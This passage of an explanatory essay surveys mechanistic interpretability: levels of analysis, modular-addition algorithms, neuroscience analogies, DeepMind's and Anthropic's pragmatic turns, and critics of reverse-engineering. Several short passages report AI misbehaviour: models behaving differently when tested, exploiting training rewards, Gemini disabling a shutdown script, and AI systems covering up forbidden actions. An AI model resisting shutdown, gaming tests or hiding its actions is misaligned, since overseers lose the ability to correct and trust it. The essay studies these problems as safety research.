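| Computational | What does the system compute, and why? | The sum of the prices, because the customer owes the total | The position on the clock after adding two numbers, because training rewards it |
| Algorithmic | By what steps, and on what representation? | Adds decimal digits from the right and carries | Turns the numbers into angles and combines them |
| Implementational | In what material? | Gears or silicon | Weights, attention and neurons |

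An answer at one level narrows down the answers at the others without settling them. For example, a machine that adds may work in decimal or in binary, but if its wheels have ten teeth each, it probably doesn't use binary.

### Clock arithmetic in a small transformer

A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. This is modular addition. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) describes a one-layer transformer trained to do it with 113 in place of 12. The network was trained on 30% of all possible pairs of numbers and soon memorised them. It got nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

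To find out what the network had learned, they examined its weights and activations. It represents a number a as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network does with two identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

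On a 12-hour clock with w = 30°, the number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and the second gives 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the angle of the number 1. The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest at the correct answer.

On a single circle of 113 numbers with frequency k = 1, the correct answer would score 1 and the number next to it 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by adding the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the next number about −2. A formula that adds scores from these five circles accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved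 slightly.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and described another that computes the same function. The clock has to multiply a term from one input by a term from the other, as in cos(wa)cos(wb), which a transformer can do with its attention layer. Zhong and colleagues trained some networks on remainders after division by 59 with attention fixed at a constant value, and these networks still learned the task.

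They use what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

and it lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre that depends only on the sum. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 lies directly opposite, at 195°. Both pairs add up to 1, and doubling either angle leads to 30°. The network can roughly double an angle t using absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

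The two algorithms give a possible answer c slightly different scores:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, which lies on every line. Networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%.

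Zhong and colleagues identified the pizza algorithm in the network with constant attention because the score of the correct answer depended on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. On single circles, that formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. As they trained networks with attention progressively closer to normal, the algorithm switched rather abruptly from pizza to clock. Both algorithms use numbers represented on circles, but only 34% of the one-layer transformers that mastered the task represented them this way, and the researchers left the rest for later study.

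### One algorithm at a higher level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify, for example, a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be in the list 3, 10, 17 and so on, and also in the list 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it must be 10. In the networks, each neuron fires when the answer belongs to a certain group of evenly spaced numbers. Neurons with different frequencies pick out different groups, and the network outputs the number that best fits all of them. McCracken and colleagues compare the abstract algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can write with either of two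 data structures.

Any two networks with the same outputs look alike if the description is abstract enough, since both "add a and b". McCracken and colleagues' account is more informative because it predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the modulus n. They found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. The exception is a network with one hidden layer and no learned representation of its inputs, which uses about n/2 frequencies. They don't know why adding a layer changes this.

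They later connected their work to Marr and described the shared algorithm as a computational-level solution. The algorithm concerns how the network adds, so by Marr's definitions it seems to belong at the algorithmic level. Evidently, even people who find the levels useful can have trouble telling them apart.

In December 2025, much the same team went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They took a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and studied all the first-layer neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, the neurons' combined activity formed the flat disc expected of a pizza network, with more than 99% of the variation in two dimensions. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. The team concludes that the clock, as first described, is possible in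 theory but does not arise naturally. If they are right, Nanda and colleagues had a good formula for the network's scores but a partly wrong account of how its neurons produce them.

Networks that received the two numbers side by side, rather than added together, formed a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place both shapes in the same family, because the disc is a flattened version of the doughnut. Again, whether the two count as the same solution depends on the level of description.

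Two studies from 2026 extend the example at the top and bottom levels. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) explains why circles appear. The order and grouping of numbers do not affect their sum, and if a network learns this about numbers that wrap around, its representations should form a closed loop. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model (a kind of image generator) that had learned to add numbers presented as images.

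### The framework applied to factual recall

Vilas and colleagues want similar explanations for language models, and work through the example of a model recalling a fact. They first define the task precisely. Given a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital", the model must supply the attribute that completes the fact. Researchers should also check that the model really has this ability and is not using a shortcut, as the classifier did when it recognised wolves by the snow.

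The next step is to propose an algorithm. In the suggested one, the model raises the score of every word associated with France and every word associated with "capital", adds the increases, and picks the word with the highest total. With invented numbers, France might add 3 each to "Paris" and "wine", and "capital" might add 2 each to "Paris" and "Rome", so the model would pick "Paris" with a total of 5.

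Vilas and colleagues restore a level between the algorithm and the implementation that Marr and Tomaso Poggio included in 1976 but later researchers dropped. This level contains primitives, the basic operations that a system reuses across tasks. Their candidate here is a memory made of paired vectors. One vector in each pair detects a pattern, such as "France", and the other adds associated information. Both the neuron layers and the attention layers of a transformer can implement such a memory, so researchers know what to look for and where. If they find no such pairs, they have to revise the proposed algorithm.

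Vilas and colleagues also ask for severe tests, which a wrong explanation would very probably fail. An explanation's predictions should differ from those for an untrained model and from those of rival mechanisms. Their paper contains no new experiment, and other researchers had already partly explained factual recall, so the paper cannot show that the framework leads to mechanisms faster than other approaches. But researchers can easily follow one of its suggestions and try a method first on a system whose design is already known.

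### A microprocessor with every connection known

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, had already put neuroscience to such a test using the MOS 6502, a processor found, with small variations, in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it. Jonas and Kording ran ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip, and treated each game as a behaviour, as if the chip were an animal.

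"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first lesioned a chip by jamming one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checking whether the system could still draw the first frame of each of three games. All three games failed in 1,560 cases, and the lesion had no effect in 1,565. Another 186 transistors were necessary for only one of the games. Transistors perform simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that have nothing to do with any particular game, but a neuroscientist might mistakenly conclude from these results that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors.

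Other standard methods also produced plausible results. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. An analysis of the connections sorted the transistors into several types, though the chip has only one physical type. A method for inferring causes identified some influences correctly but missed others. When Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, two signals followed the chip's clock and a third showed when the chip was reading or writing memory.

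These last findings were true, but no method revealed the basic cycle that computer science students learn. A processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the unit that carries it out, stores the result and starts again. Jonas and Kording thought they would have done better with experiments that isolated one computation, or with better theories. For example, a theory that processors contain adders would have let them look for one.

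Brown (2014) retells an older joke on the same theme in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. An engineer who wants to understand a radio traces its components and draws a circuit diagram, whereas a biologist gets a hundred radios, removes a transistor from each and listens for a buzz. Cammarata and colleagues worked more like the engineer when they read the weights of the curve detectors and rebuilt them by hand. The microprocessor study is therefore stronger evidence against relying on ablations or correlations alone than against circuits research as a whole. But the engineer already knows what amplifiers and resistors are for, and nobody has a comparable list of components and their functions for language models.

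### The lesson from connectomes

A connectome is a complete map of a nervous system's connections. The full map for the tiny worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain how its nervous system produces its behaviour, according to He and colleagues. Efforts to map the human brain raised similar hopes, but Vilas and colleagues quote a 2021 verdict that such approaches had "overpromised and underdelivered". They say this is because a circuit rarely corresponds to exactly one function, and because nobody can search such a large map without prior ideas about what to look for.

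Researchers have a more complete record of an artificial network than of any brain, so they cannot blame missing data if they fail to explain it. But complete data does not guarantee an explanation. Jonas and Kording had equally complete information about their chip, and the neuroscience methods they tried still did not explain how it worked. They don't consider connectomes useless, since they could not have simulated the chip without its wiring diagram.

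### The bottom-up reply

Supporters of bottom-up research can answer that researchers who search from the top down easily find what they expect, as with Olah's imaginary dog-head probe. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki similarly argues that most words for behaviour are older than brain science, with little guarantee that they correspond to distinct mechanisms in the brain. "Planning" and "deception" might not correspond to distinct mechanisms in a language model either.

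The clock formula accounted for about three quarters of the variation in modular addition networks that used the pizza algorithm, so a researcher who looked only for the clock might have wrongly accepted it. Zhong and colleagues discovered the pizza because they noticed patterns that the clock did not explain.

A second reply is that artificial networks allow experiments that are impossible in brains. Researchers can train hundreds of copies of a network with one change in design, or replace "Dallas" with "Oakland" in a prompt and leave the rest alone. Jonas and Kording lacked such clean experiments when they had only whole games to work with. But they could freely manipulate their simulated chip, so access alone isn't enough. A researcher also needs to know which comparison would isolate a step, and that usually takes at least a rough idea of the algorithm.

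Vilas and colleagues think neuroscientists overstated the promise of working only from the top down or only from the bottom up, and they recommend doing both at once. Research on modular addition supports that advice. Nanda and colleagues needed trigonometry to make sense of the weights, and later researchers corrected their account by looking more closely at the neurons.

### Several levels in language models

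The 2025 and 2026 experiments on capital cities come close to explaining a language model in this way. Lindsey and colleagues used learned features to find the steps from city to state and from state to capital, and Arora and colleagues found the same steps using a model's own neurons. The agreement suggests that this algorithm does not depend on which parts researchers choose to study. The explanation is still incomplete, because Lindsey and colleagues did not measure how much Haiku's direct route from Dallas to Austin contributes.

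The workspace study of 2026 started at the highest level, with a theory of what a workspace does in the brain, and then looked for the attention heads that carry its contents. Vilas and colleagues had recommended checking whether a mechanism stays the same in other models, as Nanda's group did with Qwen. Where Qwen showed no clear intermediate step, the J-lens may read it less well, or Qwen may use a different algorithm, just as two networks can add numbers in different ways.

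Deception shows how much work remains at the top level. He and colleagues list questions about it at all three levels:

- **Computational:** what counts as lying for an AI system, and what determines whether a model lies or answers truthfully?
- **Algorithmic:** how does the model represent the truth and the intention to deceive, and how do these combine to produce the answer?
- **Implementational:** which layers, neurons or attention heads carry this out?

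In 2024 they judged that most interpretability research addressed the implementation level and that the computational level was relatively unexplored. Olah's difficulty in defining "deliberately" is a problem at the computational level. A researcher might find a circuit that is active whenever a model states a falsehood. The researcher would need a definition of lying, as well as the weights, to decide whether the circuit is for lying, writing fiction or making honest mistakes.

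## The cases for useful tools first, and against reverse-engineering altogether

Bottom-up researchers and their critics from cognitive neuroscience disagree about how to explain a network, but both want an explanation. Other researchers study networks' internals mainly to find and fix problems, and they judge a method by how much it helps. A more sceptical group doubts that people can reverse-engineer a large network at all, or that they need to.

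### The 2022 survey's complaint

Räuker and colleagues called the state of interpretability research in 2022 "largely unproductive". They credited some methods with practical results, such as exposing biases in networks, but wanted tools that would be more useful to engineers. They asked for more work on diagnosing failures, debugging, and adversaries, which are inputs designed to make a network go wrong. They also wanted benchmarks for comparing methods on the same task.

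Tests of usefulness can produce surprises. Researchers had spent years generating images that excite a single neuron. One study in the survey tested how well these images help people predict the neuron's responses to new pictures, and found that ordinary photographs that excite the neuron can help more.

A debugging test needs a flaw that the organisers already know about so that they can check the answers, which nobody can do for an ordinary model. Amodei describes a test at Anthropic in which a red team deliberately trained a fault into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task. Several blue teams then tried to work out what was wrong, some of them with interpretability tools.

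*Zoom In* objects that a false explanation can still be useful. This is a serious problem for surveys of user satisfaction. It matters less when investigators have to find a planted fault, because a false explanation will usually send them to the wrong place. But a team can also find the fault by other means, such as a lucky guess or a clue in the training data, so success does not prove that its explanation of the network is true.

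### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and their colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why they had given up "ambitious reverse-engineering". They were disappointed with their own and others' progress, and listed several obstacles. Sparse autoencoders still reproduced a network's activations with a significant error, which showed no sign of going away. Superposition could spread a feature across several layers. Networks also compensate for damage. If a component adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and later layers add an extra 4 when it is missing, ablating it lowers the score by only 1, so a researcher will underestimate its role.

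Newer models are even harder to reverse-engineer because they produce long chains of reasoning, generate words partly at random and use tools. A circuit that explains one word therefore explains little of what they do. Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in 2025 that the most ambitious vision he once had for the field was probably dead.

The team also saw new opportunities because models had started to recognise tests and exploit flaws in their training rewards. Researchers could now study such behaviour directly instead of speculating about it. The team's priority was the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They thought AGI might be two to five years away, and particularly valued research that could produce useful results by then.

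#### How the team chooses problems

A project now starts from what the team calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well. The researchers then pick a proxy task they can attempt on today's models to check whether they are getting closer to that goal.

One North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently when people test them. The proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model. Anthropic's researchers did so with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and bad behaviour that the tests had missed reappeared. They used a steering vector, a direction that they added to or subtracted from the model's activations. They derived it from one pair of contrasting prompts. In its simplest form, the method is

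v = h(prompt that looks like a test) − h(prompt that looks like real use)

h′ = h − αv

where h is the activation at some layer and α sets the strength of the change. More complicated methods, including sparse autoencoders, did no better.

Proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" would score well on a benchmark full of them but fail on a model that lies strategically. The team therefore tells researchers to keep asking how a method could do well on the proxy task without achieving the real goal.

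Researchers can also begin with curiosity, but the team aims to know within about two weeks whether a line of work is promising. One such project compared a reasoning model, which works through problems in writing, with the base model that its developers had started from. The researchers measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token, using

D = Σ p log(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. The models mostly agreed. The largest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model continued fairly well. They guessed that training had mainly taught the model when to go back. To test this, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide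 when it should backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The team tries the simplest method first, even if that method ignores the model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

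Smith and his co-authors say that this broader programme is no longer mechanistic interpretability, and that the name doesn't matter. They still use sparse autoencoders to discover things nobody thought to look for, but they have given the method lower priority because of poor results on other tasks. They call reverse-engineering one bet among several and do not want everyone to abandon it, but they want people to judge it as they would any other method, by its results on tasks and not by its reconstruction error.

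### Anthropic's change of direction

In a statement of 3 December 2026, Lindsey also admits that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but gives more weight to urgent demand. The demand comes partly from newer models doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, and partly from incidents in which Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such an incident, investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" and what in the situation influenced it. Lindsey's team has put significant effort into investigating these incidents, and also wants to predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour.

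The team has made more progress in turning activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model that they want to study. The first copy turns an activation h into a written description. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation as ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the error

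‖h − ĥ‖²

small, so the description has to contain information about h. A reader can understand it without tracing any circuits, and the researchers used such descriptions in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. But the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful, so they checked the audit's findings with other methods. Lindsey does not yet consider tools of this kind reliable enough to be the main defence.

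Anthropic's team keeps more of the older aim than DeepMind's does. It still does basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training, though at several levels of abstraction and no longer mainly through circuits. It also allows more research driven by curiosity. According to Smith, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's assistant character is, and ran for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character, and only then thought of practical tests for it. DeepMind's team admires this work but thinks it depends on unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

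### What a focus on use may cost

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, warns that tests of usefulness will crowd out understanding. Methods that look inside a model take extra effort, but people compare them with simpler methods that don't look inside. Research then survives if it beats the simpler methods, whether or not it explains anything. The post gives the example of natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given phrase, and the model that writes the description may make things up.

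A commenter on DeepMind's announcement made the related objection that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

The objection only partly applies to DeepMind's rules, under which a correct prediction can count as success on a proxy task. For example, if one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should stop the refusals. The rules are stricter about the choice of model. The team wants an especially convincing reason before anyone studies toy networks or very small language models, because the findings may not carry over. Researchers worked out the clock and pizza algorithms in toy networks.

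More people still worked on reverse-engineering than on the pragmatic approach in 2025. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that pragmatic interpretability had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. Its page on *Reverse engineering* put the figure for reverse-engineering at 100 to 200.

### Whether a large network is too complex to explain

In the AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that reverse-engineering was a mistake from the start. They class modern AI models, like the weather and the brain, as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another through weak connections. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. People often can't explain even their own choices, such as why they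 took one parking space over the one beside it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that advanced models are probably too large to compress into an explanation a person could hold in mind. The weights of such a model fill terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, people could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They cite a similar remark by Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to determine whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

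A partial summary would leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. If a model makes a million decisions a day and a summary correctly describes 99.9% of them, it is wrong about a thousand decisions a day, and readers can't tell from the summary which ones.

The one-paragraph limit on explanations is too strict. Nobody can hold a whole operating system in mind either, but programmers understand it well enough to look up the part they need, and Olah never expected a short explanation of a large model. Some networks can also be described very briefly. For example, one formula with five frequencies describes how a small transformer scores the answers to all 12,769 pairs of numbers in modular addition. But addition follows a simple rule, and most of what a chatbot does may not. The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer, because Olah's most ambitious aim was to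 establish claims that hold for every input.

The essay also criticises the field's record, calling the returns "roughly nonexistent". Two of its examples, saliency maps and feature visualisation, are weak evidence against reverse-engineering because neither method tries to recover an algorithm. Two other examples are more relevant. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. Those components did the task less well when the researchers changed its format slightly.

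Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, for example to make a model more honest. This counts as inner interpretability under the 2022 survey's definition, and it is close to the steering that DeepMind's team favours. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer it partly because models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests to them that single components reveal little. But parts of a system can have specific functions even if the system still works without some of them, just as each engine on an airliner has a function even though the plane can fly on one.

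### Whether anyone needs an interpretation

The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions in *Against Interpretability* (2020) whether machine learning has a "black box problem". She argues that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technical method has delivered what they asked for. She also points out that people usually want an interpretation for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. She argues that they should ask directly how to achieve that purpose, since the best way may not involve interpreting the algorithm.

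Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of loan applications from men and 45% from women with the same finances. An auditor can discover this gap from the decisions alone, and the bank can retrain the model and measure it again. Researchers likewise explained and stopped Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading its output and changing the prompt.

This works when the relevant facts show up in behaviour, but a deceptive model may behave well in every test. Amodei compares testing for deception from the outside with asking people whether they are terrorists. How they answer may be informative, but you can't rely on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed its tests partly by recognising that they were tests. Krishnan's advice to start from the goal is sound even in this case. Anthropic's researchers needed a direction for one concept, and their understanding of the rest of the model was very incomplete.

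### Building models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants people to understand the models that affect their lives, but objects to explaining opaque models afterwards. Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it matched the original completely, the original would be unnecessary, but if it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases and the user doesn't know which ones.

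A second model can also predict the output correctly but use different factors from the original. US courts use a commercial program, COMPAS, to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of its scores that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, since other factors, such as age and criminal history, correlate with race. The same objection applies to attribution graphs, which describe a replacement model.

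#### The rule list and COMPAS

Rudin's alternative for COMPAS is short enough to state in full. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- of any age with more than three.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of those facts, the chance that a form contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

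A program called CORELS found the list by searching for the rules with the smallest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be worth adding. A list of three rules that gets 35% wrong would score 0.38, and one of six rules that gets 33% wrong would score 0.39, so the program would choose the shorter list for its lower score. The search is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

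Rudin argues that readable models can be as accurate as black boxes, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful facts, though many people assume otherwise. She expects good readable models to exist in many fields because a limited amount of data usually allows many different models that predict almost equally well, and a large, varied set of them probably includes a simple one. She proposes that governments ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists.

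Her case is strong for courts and lenders, but it doesn't extend easily to photographs or language, where the input is not a table of meaningful facts. For images, she describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures and adding up the similarities. It is about as accurate as the ordinary network it was made from. But most of it is still an ordinary deep network, so a user can learn that the bird's throat resembles a sparrow's throat in a training picture, but not how the network measured the resemblance.

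### Transformers with few connections

OpenAI researchers tried to build a readable language model in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept from nearly all of them. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left, so each neuron could read from and write to just a few places in the residual stream.

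The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it while holding everything else at its average activation. In the sparse models, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. When they disabled only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply.

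The circuit for closing a string has nine connections. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which mark the model writes.

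Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested, and understanding it let the researchers predict a mistake. The model averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, then compares the average with a threshold. For example, if the threshold were 0.15, two open brackets among 10 tokens would average 0.2, and the model would correctly treat the list as nested. Among 40 tokens they would average 0.05, and it would treat the list as flat. As predicted, the model failed on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

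#### What readability costs

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. At a given total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

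Even the small models are not fully readable. The researchers chose three circuits to examine by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In more complex circuits, some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things. Removing weights does not guarantee clearer neurons, either, since a study cited in the 2022 survey found no improvement in pruned networks. The evidence for networks trained to be sparse looks better. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

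Gao and colleagues hope to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A similar edit for a second task had a weaker effect. The bridges make the sparse model useful, but Rudin's objection applies again because a second model is explaining the first.

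### The argument for patience

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers the sceptics one at a time. Some think networks are too complex to understand. He argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite their complexity. This is a reason to try, but it gives little assurance of success. The microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied was also closed, deterministic and made by people, and the standard methods of neuroscience did not explain it.

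Others complain that interpretability has not improved AI. In response, Potts cites Zeiler and Fergus, who used their pictures of a network's features to design a better image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads, which led to better language models of another type. Some of his other examples, including the work that let models handle much longer texts, count only because he defines interpretability as almost any careful study of how networks behave. Critics of reverse-engineering could accept all these examples and still doubt that anyone should trace circuits.

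On safety, Potts largely agrees with the critics. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, circuit analysis played no part. In August 2025, Potts still had no success story for interpretability in safety. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on behavioural tests for now and invest in interpretability for when those tests began to fail. Lindsey's reasons for Anthropic's shift suggest that the tests have begun to fail, but the team has responded mainly with monitoring and investigations rather than a complete map of circuits.

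Amodei argued in April 2025 that interpretability was in a race with advances in AI. He expected it to become a reliable way of diagnosing even very advanced models within five to ten years, but he thought AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He called for more researchers to join the field. He also supported export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to work on interpretability. By his own estimates, even that lead might be too short. DeepMind's team preferred tools that work now because of the same short timetable, so urgency alone does not favour reverse-engineering.

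Bottom-up researchers can answer that nobody should expect the benefits before the groundwork is done. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2025), Sharkey, Batson and colleagues wrote that the field had to solve many problems before people could realise many of its scientific and practical benefits. Their co-authors included Nanda and Lindsey, whose teams later changed course, and Stephen Casper, who had co-written the critical survey of 2022. Cammarata is more hopeful. He thinks researchers gave up on reading neurons directly because the network they knew best had unusual design flaws. If he is right, slow progress so far is weaker evidence of how hard the task is.

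Potts adds that number theory seemed useless until people needed modern encryption, and that many researchers once dismissed neural networks as a dead end. Such examples show that a neglected field can prove useful, but not how often, since people remember the successes. DeepMind's team has a better test, which is to ask long-term projects for milestones. Gao and colleagues suggest a milestone that outsiders could check, a series of readable models with abilities up to GPT-3's. They also accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

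## Whether the parts of a network are its neurons or learned features

To reverse-engineer a network, researchers have to decide what to count as its parts. Neurons are the obvious candidates because every network is already divided into them, but a great many appeared to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. *Zoom In* describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who worked on the paper, recalls that almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret.

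Neurons in language models seemed less interpretable. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI used one language model to explain the neurons of another, and about 1.7% of them were interpretable by its most generous measure.

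Polysemantic neurons threatened the programme because they make weights hard to interpret. Suppose the cat-and-car neuron has a weight of 2 to a neuron that helps detect pets. The weight is useful when the picture shows a cat, but when it shows a car, the weight pushes the network towards "pet" and something else has to cancel the push. A researcher can't tell from the weight which of these effects the network learned it for. Ablation is ambiguous too, since removing the neuron may damage the recognition of both cats and cars.

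### Three features in two dimensions

For several years, superposition was the leading explanation. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent more than one feature.

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, though, and superposition is only one possible cause. For example, a network can multiply two numbers using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

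which for 3 and 2 gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. The neurons that do this respond to the sum and the difference, so a researcher who varies x and y one at a time will find that each neuron responds to both. Yet there are only two quantities, and the network has room for them.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, use a standard toy model to study superposition. A matrix W compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h, and the same matrix, transposed, reads them out again:

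h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Take three features that share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Let b be zero. Each feature then has a weight of 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the others, and the toy model gives these results:

| Features in the input | Read out | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
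| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

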